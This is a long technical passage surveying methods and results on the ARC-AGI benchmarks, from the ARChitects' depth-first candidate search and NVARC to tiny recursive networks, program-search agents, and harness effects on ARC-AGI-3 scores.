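A trained model still has to settle on at most two answers. Taking the most probable token at each step gives only one grid, and random sampling can produce the same grid many times. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, used a more systematic search, described in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025).

The probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model is certain of the first two rows of the mirror puzzle's answer, but gives the first cell of the last row a 70% chance of being 9, a 25% chance of being 0 and a 5% chance of being 7. A depth-first search follows the 9 to the end of the grid, then returns to that cell and follows the 0. It skips the 7 because any grid on that branch would have a probability of at most 5%, below the 9% threshold the ARChitects set. Since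 the probabilities of all grids add up to 1, at most 11 grids can pass the threshold.

This works only if the model is nearly certain of most cells. If it gave each cell of a 10 by 10 grid a probability of 98%, the whole grid would have a probability of 13% and pass the threshold. At 97% per cell, the grid's probability would be 5%, and the search would miss it. A lower threshold lets the search find more correct grids. On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the search found the right grid for 76.0% of the tasks with a threshold of 9%, producing about nine candidates per task. With a threshold of 0.5%, it found the right grid for 83.5%, but it produced 85 candidates per task and the total running time was more than six times as long. The final score rose by only 0.2 points.

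The usual alternatives were slower. Sampling four random answers for each transformed version took four times as long as the search at 9% and found only slightly more correct grids. Beam search, which extends several partial grids at once, reached the same final score but needed about twice the memory.

### Choosing between them

The ARChitects used the same model to rank the candidates. They transformed each candidate and its task together in 16 ways and computed the probability the model assigned to the candidate each time. They multiplied the 16 probabilities and submitted the two candidates with the highest products.

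Because the model writes its answer from the top-left cell onwards, turning a puzzle on its side changes which cells it has to decide first. A mistake that looks plausible in one orientation may look very unlikely in another. Suppose there are only two views:

| Candidate | View 1 | View 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong grid | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.016 |
| Right grid | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.075 |

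The average ranks the wrong grid higher because the model gives it a very high probability in view 1. The product ranks the right grid higher because one very low probability makes a candidate's product low. In the ARChitects' tests, ranking by the product gave 71.6%, against 66.6% for the average and 63.5% for the single highest probability.

Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to combine views:

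> distance of the combination from the truth = average distance of the views + log Z

The combination is the geometric mean of the views' probabilities, and *Z* is the total of these means over all possible grids. Distance means Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Log *Z* is never above zero and falls as the views disagree more, so the combination is at least as good as the average view. It may still be worse than the best view, and it can't help if every view favours the same wrong rule.

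Other teams choose answers by voting. Akyürek and colleagues take the three most frequent answers within each type of transformation, then the two most frequent overall. Their score was close to what they would have got by picking the correct answer every time the model produced it.

Test-time training raised the share of public tasks that the ARChitects' model solved with two sampled answers from 18.3% to 44.5%. Better ways of generating and choosing answers then added about as much again. Sampling one answer from each of 16 views of a task and keeping the two most probable raised the score to 62.5%. Ranking answers by the product of their probabilities across the views raised it to 67.6%, and depth-first search raised it to 71.6%.

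### Results from 2024

Akyürek and colleagues' final system, an 8-billion-parameter model with test-time training and voting, solved 47.1% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. The same procedure scored higher, at 53.0%, when applied to the direct generator from Li and colleagues' system, BARC. That model had scored 39.3% with BARC's own simpler form of test-time training. Adding BARC's program-writing model raised the total to 61.9% (62.8% in the paper's table), close to the average online worker's score.

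Test-time training also narrowed the difference between direct generation and program induction. BARC's direct generator had solved 42.2% of the tasks that its program writer solved. With Akyürek and colleagues' procedure, it solved 73.5% of them. So a model that writes grids directly could solve some of the tasks that had seemed to need a program, once it had been trained on their demonstrations.

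The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the same figure. This is a large drop of about 14 points from its score on the public tasks, though those were easier than the hidden ones.

The ARChitects started from a Mistral-NeMo-Minitron model with 8 billion parameters and cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, so that the tokeniser could not merge neighbouring cells. The only outside data they trained on was RE-ARC, Hodel's collection of new examples for the 400 training tasks, because they worried that other collections might contain tasks closely resembling the evaluation tasks. During the test, they trained a rank-32 adapter for 64 steps on each task, which took 51 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

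The ARChitects' contest entry scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, according to Nguyen and Trinh. MindsAI scored higher, at 55.5%, but did not release its code, so the ARChitects won first prize. Cole and Osman give MindsAI's final score on the private set as 58%.

Franzen and colleagues estimate a cost of about 2 cents per task, assuming a rental price of 36 cents an hour. The run on the public set of 400 tasks took 20 hours and 50 minutes, or just over three minutes per task. The estimate excludes 98 hours of earlier fine-tuning on an H100, a much faster data-centre processor. Including it would add nearly 15 minutes of processor time per task.

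### NVARC in 2025

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for these systems, and the 2024 methods scored in the low single digits when it came out. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on its private tasks, at about 20 cents per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%.

NVIDIA explains that long reasoning would not fit into the contest's twelve hours, so NVARC did it beforehand. Larger models invented new puzzles, and NVARC trained a Qwen3 model with at most 4 billion parameters on 3.26 million augmented samples to write grids directly. During the test, NVARC trained a rank-256 adapter for each task, eight times the rank the ARChitects used, and then searched for and ranked candidates as the ARChitects had. According to ARC Prize (2025), the entry also included parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network described below.

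Later work improved the result with the same basic method. The model that NVARC released afterwards scored 29.72% on hidden tasks. Nguyen and Trinh trained it further on real ARC tasks and rewrote the schedule to use all four of the contest's processors. With these changes, it averaged 33.06% over five runs on the semi-private tasks, with a best run of 34.86%.

Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, tried to improve these recipes by also training models to prefer the correct grid over a near miss, such as a copy shifted by a few cells. The best version raised NVARC's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks from 30.83% to 33.06%, a gain of fewer than three tasks out of 120. They list NVARC's recipe at 96.25% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but this figure needs caution because at least 367 of those 400 tasks reappear in ARC-AGI-2's public training set, so any model trained on that set has already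 seen most of the answers.

### Small networks trained from scratch

All of these systems start with a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, but other researchers start with random weights and train only on puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025, has 27 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than the ARChitects' model. Sapient reported a score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and attributed it to a brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast one handles details.

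HRM's software splits every task into separate input-output pairs and gives each rotated or recoloured version of the task its own identifier. The network receives only an input grid and an identifier, so it doesn't see the demonstrations when it answers. Training therefore has to store the task's rule in the network's weights and in the embedding, a list of numbers learned for each identifier. Sapient trained HRM on the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks together with those of other tasks, so test-time training and ordinary training are a single run.

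The ARC Prize Foundation tested HRM and then took it apart, as ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes. On the semi-private sets it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 per task, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.68. The researchers then ran these experiments on the public tasks:

- They replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer, the standard design of language models, with the same number of parameters. It came within about five points of HRM without any tuning.
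- HRM repeatedly feeds its draft answer back into itself. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training: a network trained with 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher, even when it made only one pass at test time.
- HRM used 1,000 transformed versions of each task, but 300 gave almost the same score, and 30 came within 4%.
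- They trained only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, leaving out the 560 other tasks. The score fell from 41% to 31%.

ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns the specific tasks it is tested on, and that this is not leakage because the test outputs are never used in training. The 31% score doesn't rule out that training on one task helps with others, because the network still trained on 400 tasks together. ARC Prize guessed that a network trained on one task at a time would score about 21%, the level of CompressARC, Liao and Gu's single-puzzle network.

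mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post, supplies the missing experiment for a different network. This is an ordinary transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for 67 cents in total, including the training. Training separately on each task cut the score to 20%. More than half of its performance therefore depended on learning many tasks together, which suggests that ARC Prize understated how much the tasks help one another. An earlier version, in mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had scored 27.5% for $2.

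Two other changes lowered the score of mvakde's network almost as much. It scored 24% without an embedding for each task, and also 24% when its position code treated a grid as one long line instead of using rows and columns.

The best-known small network is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which won the 2025 contest's first prize for papers. It replaces HRM's two modules with one network of 7 million parameters that keeps a draft answer and a separate internal state. The network updates the state several times using the question and the draft, then uses the state to improve the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. According to ARC Prize, the ARC-AGI-2 run cost $252, or about $2.10 per task. The run was far too slow for the contest, so McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation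 of Tiny Recursive Models*, trained a TRM beforehand and adapted it within the time limit.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a released version of TRM on the 400 public tasks. The model solved 40.00% with a vote over 1,000 transformed versions of each task and 29.25% with a single pass. Its accuracy was 38.25% after the first round of updates and 40.50% at the end, so repeated refinement added little at test time. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding that HRM benefits from repetition mainly in training.

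When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM the wrong task identifier, it solved nothing. This is unsurprising, because the identifier is the network's only information about which rule to apply. Replacing it is like removing the demonstrations from a language model's prompt. However, this dependence means that TRM can't attempt a new task without more training. TRM's count of 7 million parameters also leaves out the identifier embeddings, which mvakde points out hold more than 100 million trained numbers.

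Other small networks have since improved on TRM, although most comparisons are loose because the training data and training times differ. These are scores on the public evaluation tasks:

| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 41% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| mvakde's transformer | — | 44% | 7% |
| Simplified TRM | — | 50.0% | 8.3% |
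| GRAM | 10.9 million | 52.0% | 11.1% |
| URM | — | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Loop-ViT | 3.8 million | 60.1% | 10.0% |

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes the simplified TRM and notes that URM has twice as many layers and trains for twice as long. Loop-ViT, from *LoopViT* (2026), treats the grid as an image and also trains on RE-ARC puzzles before it adapts to the test tasks. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that GRAM took five days on eight GPUs. That is 960 GPU-hours, several hundred times what mvakde used, and GRAM scored eight points higher on ARC-AGI-1.

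A small network can also adapt to a task without changing its weights. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for a 150-million-parameter network that was trained on several collections of ARC-like puzzles and reads each test task's demonstrations as context. The network takes less than a second of processor time per task, but it was trained on far more puzzles than mvakde's network.

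### Where the ability lies

These results are a reason not to describe the scores as a model's ability. N8Programs reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that a transformer with 50 million parameters solves 9.0% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks when it answers directly, and 47.75% after test-time training and a choice among 128 transformed answers. Three separately adapted copies together reach 51.50%. Akyürek and colleagues found that Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters solved the same share of their 80 tasks after test-time training, although the larger one had solved more before it. If a plain transformer can replace HRM's special design and a small model can catch up with a larger one, the training procedure may account for most of the ability.

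The objection is right that the weights alone don't produce the score, but the starting model still matters. The ARChitects' full procedure scored 61.4% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 71.6% with their 8-billion-parameter model. The effect of the model's preparation is clearer on ARC-AGI-2. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the ARChitects' recipe scored 9.86% on the public tasks, while NVARC's scored 30.83% with a model about half the size. NVARC's model was newer and had trained on a large collection of synthetic puzzles.

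Cole and Osman accept that the ability lies partly in the procedure but deny that this is a fault. They treat the network and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) as one solver. In their view, ARC is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns, so a system that learns each rule during the test is doing what it should. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence well. A frozen model that solves a puzzle may have seen the rule before, whereas a model that fails, trains on three examples and then succeeds has learned something during the test.

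However, under Chollet's definition a system's built-in knowledge also counts against it, and test-time training uses a good deal of such knowledge. People chose the rotations, reflections and colour swaps because they knew how ARC's designers think, and when Akyürek and colleagues removed them, the score fell by more than half. Some of this knowledge is fair to use, since Chollet's list of assumed priors includes symmetry and rotation. But on BIG-Bench Hard, which has no such transformations, test-time training raised the score only from 50.5% to 57.8%, and the model could already do many of the tasks before this training. The score fell on one of the 27 tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions. The method therefore works outside ARC, but much of its large effect on ARC probably comes from transformations that suit grid puzzles.

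A separate problem is that HRM, TRM and mvakde's network train on hundreds of test tasks together before answering any, while a person being tested on learning would usually see one puzzle at a time. mvakde accepts this criticism. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which a pre-trained network adapts to one evaluation task and resets before the next. The ARChitects and NVARC also adapt to each task separately, so the criticism doesn't apply to their scores, but they rely on much more training beforehand.

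The evidence for efficient learning from little data is stronger for the networks trained from scratch. mvakde's network was trained on only about a thousand puzzles and no text, and it solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It solved only 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and no network in the table solved more than 16% of them. This kind of fast adaptation seems to work much better for single rules than for combinations of rules.

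By late 2026, reasoning models, which adapt to a task by reasoning in text instead of updating their weights, did better under the same contest limits. Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.67% on the semi-private tasks with a reasoning model that could check its own programs, compared with 34.86% for their best run with NVARC's grid-writing model.

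## Program search, agents and the software around a model

A model can also adapt to a task without changing its weights. It writes a program for a candidate rule, software runs the program on the demonstrations, and the model revises the program if it fails. Some systems sample thousands of programs in a fixed loop, while coding agents choose what to test next. On the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, the software around a model can change its score by dozens of points.

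### How demonstrations check a program

A solver that writes a grid for the test input gets no sign of whether it is right, because only the testers have the correct output. A program, by contrast, applies to any input, including the demonstration inputs, whose outputs the solver already has. Here is the mistaken column rule for the mirror puzzle, written in Python:

```
def transform(grid):
    out = [row[:] for row in grid]
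    for row in out:
        if row[0] != 0:
            row[2] = row[0]
            row[0] = 0
    return out
```

It returns the correct grid for demonstration 1 but leaves the 6 in demonstration 2 where it was. The software can send the model an exact report:

```
Demonstration 1: correct
Demonstration 2: row 3 should be 6 0 0, but the program returned 0 0 6
```

The model might then change the program to swap the first and third cells of every row. This version reproduces both demonstrations and also gives the right answer for the test input.

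However, the program is right only because the test grid is three cells wide, like the demonstrations. On such a grid, swapping the first and third cells is the same as reversing the row. If the test input had a row `7 8 0 0`, the correct output would be `0 0 8 7`, but the program would return `0 8 7 0`. A program could also store the two demonstration outputs and return the one that matches the input. It would pass the check but have no answer for the test input.

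Testing programs on the demonstrations rules out many wrong ones, but BARC's results showed that a program can pass them and still be wrong. Most systems keep several passing programs and submit the grids that most of those programs produce.

The check also makes it worth trying many programs. If a model has a 0.1% chance of writing a correct program for some task, 3,000 independent tries will include a correct one about 95% of the time, and the software can pick it out. If the chance is 0.001%, the same number of tries will succeed only 3% of the time. Sampling more programs therefore helps mainly on tasks that the model can nearly do.

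### From sampling to evolution

Greenblatt's 2024 system raised GPT-4o's score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks from 5% to 43%. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, put its cost at around $400 per task. At that price, the 100 semi-private tasks would have cost about $40,000, four times what the organisers now spend on a run.

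Jeremy Berman's system of the same year produced programs in generations, scored each by how well it did on the demonstrations, and had the model revise the best ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it reached 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $29 per task. In 2025 Berman switched from Python to instructions in plain English and from Claude to xAI's Grok 4, and the score rose to 79.6% at $8.42 per task. English can express rules that are awkward to program, but a model has to carry out the instructions on each demonstration, and a copying mistake can make a correct rule look wrong. Since Grok 4 was a much stronger model, it is unclear from these figures how much the change of language contributed.

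Eric Pang kept the programs and added a library of reusable concepts. Moghe and Chin, who give the figures for all these systems, list Pang's system at 77.1% for an estimated $2.56 per task. That score is close to Berman's second, at less than a third of the cost.

### SOAR: learning from failed programs

In all these systems the model stays the same however many programs it writes, so search alone eventually stops improving the results. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that also trains the model on its own attempts, combining program search with the weight updates of the previous section.

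For each task, SOAR first samples 3,000 programs independently. It then makes 3,000 revisions, each time showing the model a program along with its correct and incorrect outputs on the demonstrations. It favours programs that reproduce more of the demonstrations, but also selects some it has rarely tried. Revised programs can be revised again.

The 6,000 programs then vote. Each one runs on the test input and gives the grid it produces points equal to the share of demonstrations the program reproduces. The two grids with the most points become the answers. Programs that fail some demonstrations also count, so four programs that produce the same grid and each reproduce one demonstration out of three (4 × ⅓ ≈ 1.33 points) can outvote a single program that reproduces all three (1 point). This is rarely a problem if wrong programs produce many different grids, and the second answer gives some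 protection when they don't.

The training phase has few correct programs to learn from, because search finds none for most of the 400 training tasks. But a program that fails its own task is correct for a different task, one whose outputs are whatever the program produces. For example, the column rule above fails the mirror puzzle but solves a puzzle whose demonstrations show only left-hand cells moving. SOAR relabels failed programs in this way, which is known as hindsight learning, so every attempt gives a solved task. The 6,000 attempts on each of the 400 tasks give 2.4 million examples. Pourcel and colleagues train on at most 50 per task, half from the best programs and half from the worst, because the worst add variety. They also train the model on revisions that turned a wrong program into a right one.

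The open models used in SOAR solved 1–2% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks in a single attempt and 14–26% with search. Four rounds of searching and training added 10 to 19 points, depending on the model's size. Continuing the process on the evaluation tasks, without their answers, added another 3 to 5 points. The best final score was 52%. In the same study, GPT-4.1 solved 8% and Claude 4 Sonnet 20.75% without search. Unlike BARC, SOAR used no hand-written solutions or puzzle generators, although its models had learned Python from a vast amount of human code. ARC Prize gave SOAR second place among the papers of 2025.

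### New ideas matter more than repairs

The best controlled evidence suggests that feedback on failed demonstrations does little on its own, though it seems a natural explanation for these systems' success. Moghe and Chin tested DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, in four set-ups on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The model solved 15.5% of the tasks when it answered at once and 30% when it first wrote out its reasoning in a set structure.

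Their third set-up has two stages. In the first, five copies of the model separately study the demonstrations and describe the pattern in words. In the second, another copy reads all five descriptions, writes a Python program, tests it on the demonstrations and revises it. The system runs the second stage five times and submits the two different test grids produced by the programs that did best on the demonstrations. It solved 57.5% of the tasks at 25 cents per task.

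Moghe and Chin tested whether the system was failing to write a correct program or failing to choose it. Choosing among candidate programs by their results on the demonstrations scored about 95% as high as a perfect choice would have, so in most failures no candidate was correct. Their fourth set-up lets the program writer request two new studies of the pattern when its current idea is failing badly. This raised the score to 67.25% at 62 cents per task, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 6.5 to 13.25 points. About three-quarters of the tasks that only this version solved involved a new study.

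Removing the feedback on failed demonstrations from the two-stage system lowered the score by only 0.75 points, or three tasks. Removing the scratchpad where the program writer could think between steps lowered it by 5.75 points. The feedback helps when the idea is right and the code has a bug. If the idea is wrong, the model tends to patch the program repeatedly, as someone who believed in the column rule might add a special case for the colour 6.

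All four set-ups used tasks that DeepSeek's model may have met in training, so the differences between them are more reliable than the scores. The results should also be compared with those of reasoning models, which can drop one idea and try another within a single answer. DeepSeek's later V4 Flash scored 84% on the semi-private tasks at its lowest reasoning setting, and cost 2 cents per task at its highest. The model is newer and the tasks are different, but V4 Flash seems to do for itself much of what Moghe and Chin built software outside the model to do. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the precedent of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique that outsiders used with GPT-3 and which OpenAI later trained into its o1 model.

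Poetiq, a start-up that builds reasoning software on top of other companies' models, also lost its lead on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize verified its system on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30 per task, well ahead of every ordinary commercial model in late 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro matched that score in December without such a system, and two months later Gemini 3 Deep Think did much better for less than half the cost. Poetiq later scored 75% on the public tasks for less than $8 per task. It told The Decoder that a higher reasoning setting was probably cheaper because the model reached correct answers sooner.

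### Coding agents and the 2026 contest

In the systems above, people fixed the order of the steps. In a coding agent, the model has a workspace with files and a Python interpreter, and it decides when to inspect a grid, write a program, run it or start again. Frieder used this design for both tracks of the 2026 contest, running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each ARC-AGI-2 task, several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, so that one agent's wrong idea doesn't spread to the others. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids.

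Much of the remaining work was about memory and speed. An agent's session grows with every program it runs, and the graphics processor has to hold the model's cache for that text or recompute it after each step. Frieder kept part of this cache in the computer's main memory while programs ran. A small model, trained on earlier agent sessions, predicted the next few tokens so that the large model could check several at once. One selected entry in each track also used weights that Frieder had trained by reinforcement learning on recorded sessions. Frieder attributes the system's 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 to many complementary choices, none of them decisive.

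Nguyen and Trinh, who worked with the same model, measured how much these engineering choices matter. A standard serving program had room for 94,001 tokens of session history, enough for four requests at a time, and another had room for about 434,000. They also compared ways of shrinking the model by removing some of its specialised sub-networks. Their preferred version solved 87 of 246 practice attempts, and a smaller one solved 66. A version whose remaining sub-networks were chosen by how often ARC puzzles used them solved 58.

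A code interpreter doesn't help every model. In one of Nguyen and Trinh's tests, an agent that could run code up to three times per attempt solved 5 of 20 test inputs, while direct answers solved 7 in one run and 4 in another. The agent used 57 of its 82 code runs to explore the grids. Thirteen of the 20 inputs went unsolved by every method. Program search also needs a model that at least occasionally proposes the right rule. Nguyen and Trinh trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on up to 10,000 correct programs, and none of the 120 programs it then wrote for 15 public tasks passed the demonstrations.

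The ARC Prize Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. According to Faisal, four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won with 91.25%, and describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs came second. The four teams shared a $150,000 bonus. All winning systems are open source and run without an internet connection.

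The contest's target had been 85% since 2024, and ARC Prize had already said that 2026 would be the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Chen's top score is 4.6 points below that of GPT-6.2, the best commercial model on ARC Prize's list, but Chen had to work within the contest's hardware limits. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the semi-private tasks, more than the 2025 winner scored on the private ones.

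Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. Tufa Labs had earlier won the contest's mid-year prize with The Duck, which ARC Prize describes as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### Search without a neural network

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, searches for programs without using a learned model. It looks for the program that gives the shortest description of a task's grids, a principle Ferré also used. An evolutionary search alters and recombines candidate programs, and hand-written pattern-matchers based on Chollet's core knowledge priors guide which changes it tries. People can read every step of its reasoning, and it keeps a weighted set of possible answers instead of a single best one.

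AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, equivalent to solving 16 of 120, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Nobody trained it on puzzles, so its knowledge comes from its designers' pattern-matchers and programming language, as was the case for the program that won the 2020 contest.

AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest's computers, which leaves nearly all of the twelve hours for another system. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's 2025 winner and scored 31.53% on the semi-private tasks. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone. The evidence is thin, because NVARC's released model scores about 29% by itself and repeated runs vary by about two points. Nguyen and Trinh found that combining systems can lower the score when they compete for time. A run that gave NVARC's model the first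 four and a half hours and a reasoning model the rest scored 40.28%, while the reasoning model alone scored 44.03%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

The games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

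A solver of a grid puzzle gets its evidence for free, but a player of these games has to spend moves to get any. The score therefore depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people. The organisers call it relative human action efficiency. For each completed level, *ARC-AGI-3* defines

> level score = [ min(1.15, human moves ÷ player's moves) ]²

The human figure is the median number of moves among the people who completed the level, or the slightly worse of the two middle values when their number is even. Squaring makes waste expensive: a player that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The 1.15 limits what a player can gain from an accidental shortcut. (The formula allows a level score of up to 1.15² ≈ 1.32, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.)

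Later levels count for more. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, and the game's score is the weighted average. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human moves | Player's moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 |

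The weighted sum is 1.32 + 2.00 + 0.75 + 2.56 = 6.63, and dividing it by the total weight of 15 gives 44%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the player finished, here 10/15 or 67%, so speed on early levels can't make up for missing the last one. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

To save money, the organisers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The model then also loses the points for later levels, because a player has to finish each level to reach the next. In a five-level game, a model that needs six times the human moves to understand level 2, but would then play perfectly, scores nothing on levels 3 to 5, which carry 12 of the 15 points. The organisers call the effect negligible because a player that slow would get at most 4% for the level, but that figure covers only the level where the model is stopped.

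The score counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for hours, or write a simulator of the game and try thousands of plans in it, without penalty. People in the organisers' tests had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad. The metric measures how much experience of a game a player needs, which is close to Chollet's idea of efficient learning, but it ignores computation. ARC Prize reports the cost in dollars separately.

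A score of 100% is also above the level of an average person. Someone who gives up halfway gets nothing for the remaining levels, and half of those who finish a level are at or below its median pace. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What a model remembers between moves

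In ARC-AGI-3 the harness, the software that connects a model to the task, affects the score far more than it does on a single grid puzzle, because a game may take hundreds of moves and the harness determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. At the launch in March 2026 the organisers used a deliberately plain harness. It gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and it included the model's reply to each frame in the next prompt. The best score with this harness was 0.5%.

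OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games in July, which OpenAI found suspicious because the model had completed commercial video games in other settings. OpenAI's models reason in private before they reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each.

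OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to rediscover the rules before each move. OpenAI's own products use these settings. The company ran the test itself on public games and had an interest in the result, but the organisers later found a larger effect.

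For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ARC Prize ran both versions on the semi-private games. Its standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. What ARC Prize calls the provider adapter uses the maker's own features to preserve private reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the total cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

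| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at max effort, 45 at high and 80 at low. With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score, and every run is cheaper than its standard counterpart.

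On the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. A plausible explanation is that the harness keeps a model's visible replies but not its private reasoning, so the model loses its reasoning at low effort but keeps it when it reasons in the reply. If so, the standard score partly depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes in its replies.

With the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. It had expected move efficiency to keep separating people from machines. The 99.9% run still cost far more than human play, at an average of about $340 per game across the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game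 plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Harnesses that turn a game into a program

Other harnesses return to program search. *ARC-AGI-3* has no demonstration pairs, but every move provides a similar example, consisting of the frame before the move, the move, and the frame after it. An agent can write a program that predicts the next frame, test it against all the moves so far, and correct it when a prediction fails. Once the program is reliable, the agent can use it to search for a winning sequence without making any moves in the game.

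*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system of this kind that also simplifies its program, to avoid rules that fit only past frames. With GPT-5.5 it completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. The same model had scored 0.4% in the organisers' harness, but the games there were also harder. The agent had fairly free use of the computer it ran on, so it might have found information about the games without playing them. Earlier versions of the agent's harness did have such leaks, and the final version closes those that an audit found.

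Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 98.98% on the public games with a similar design and two Claude models, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary coding agent with the same Claude models scored 42.83%. But when a game scored below 80, they replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. A player facing hidden games wouldn't know its score and couldn't replay a game as if it were new.

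NVIDIA (2026) adapted an agent that it had built to speed up software for graphics processors. The agent keeps a persistent memory, runs its own tests, and has a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% without the agent. With it, the model completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA presents this as evidence that top performance depends on system design as well as model capability.

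The organisers distrust such results because the public games are easier than the hidden ones and anyone can study them. To show this, they released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. They also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested these on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a harness from Duke University, but stayed at 0% on another game. The organisers concluded that the models could read the frames and that hand-built strategies don't carry over to new games.

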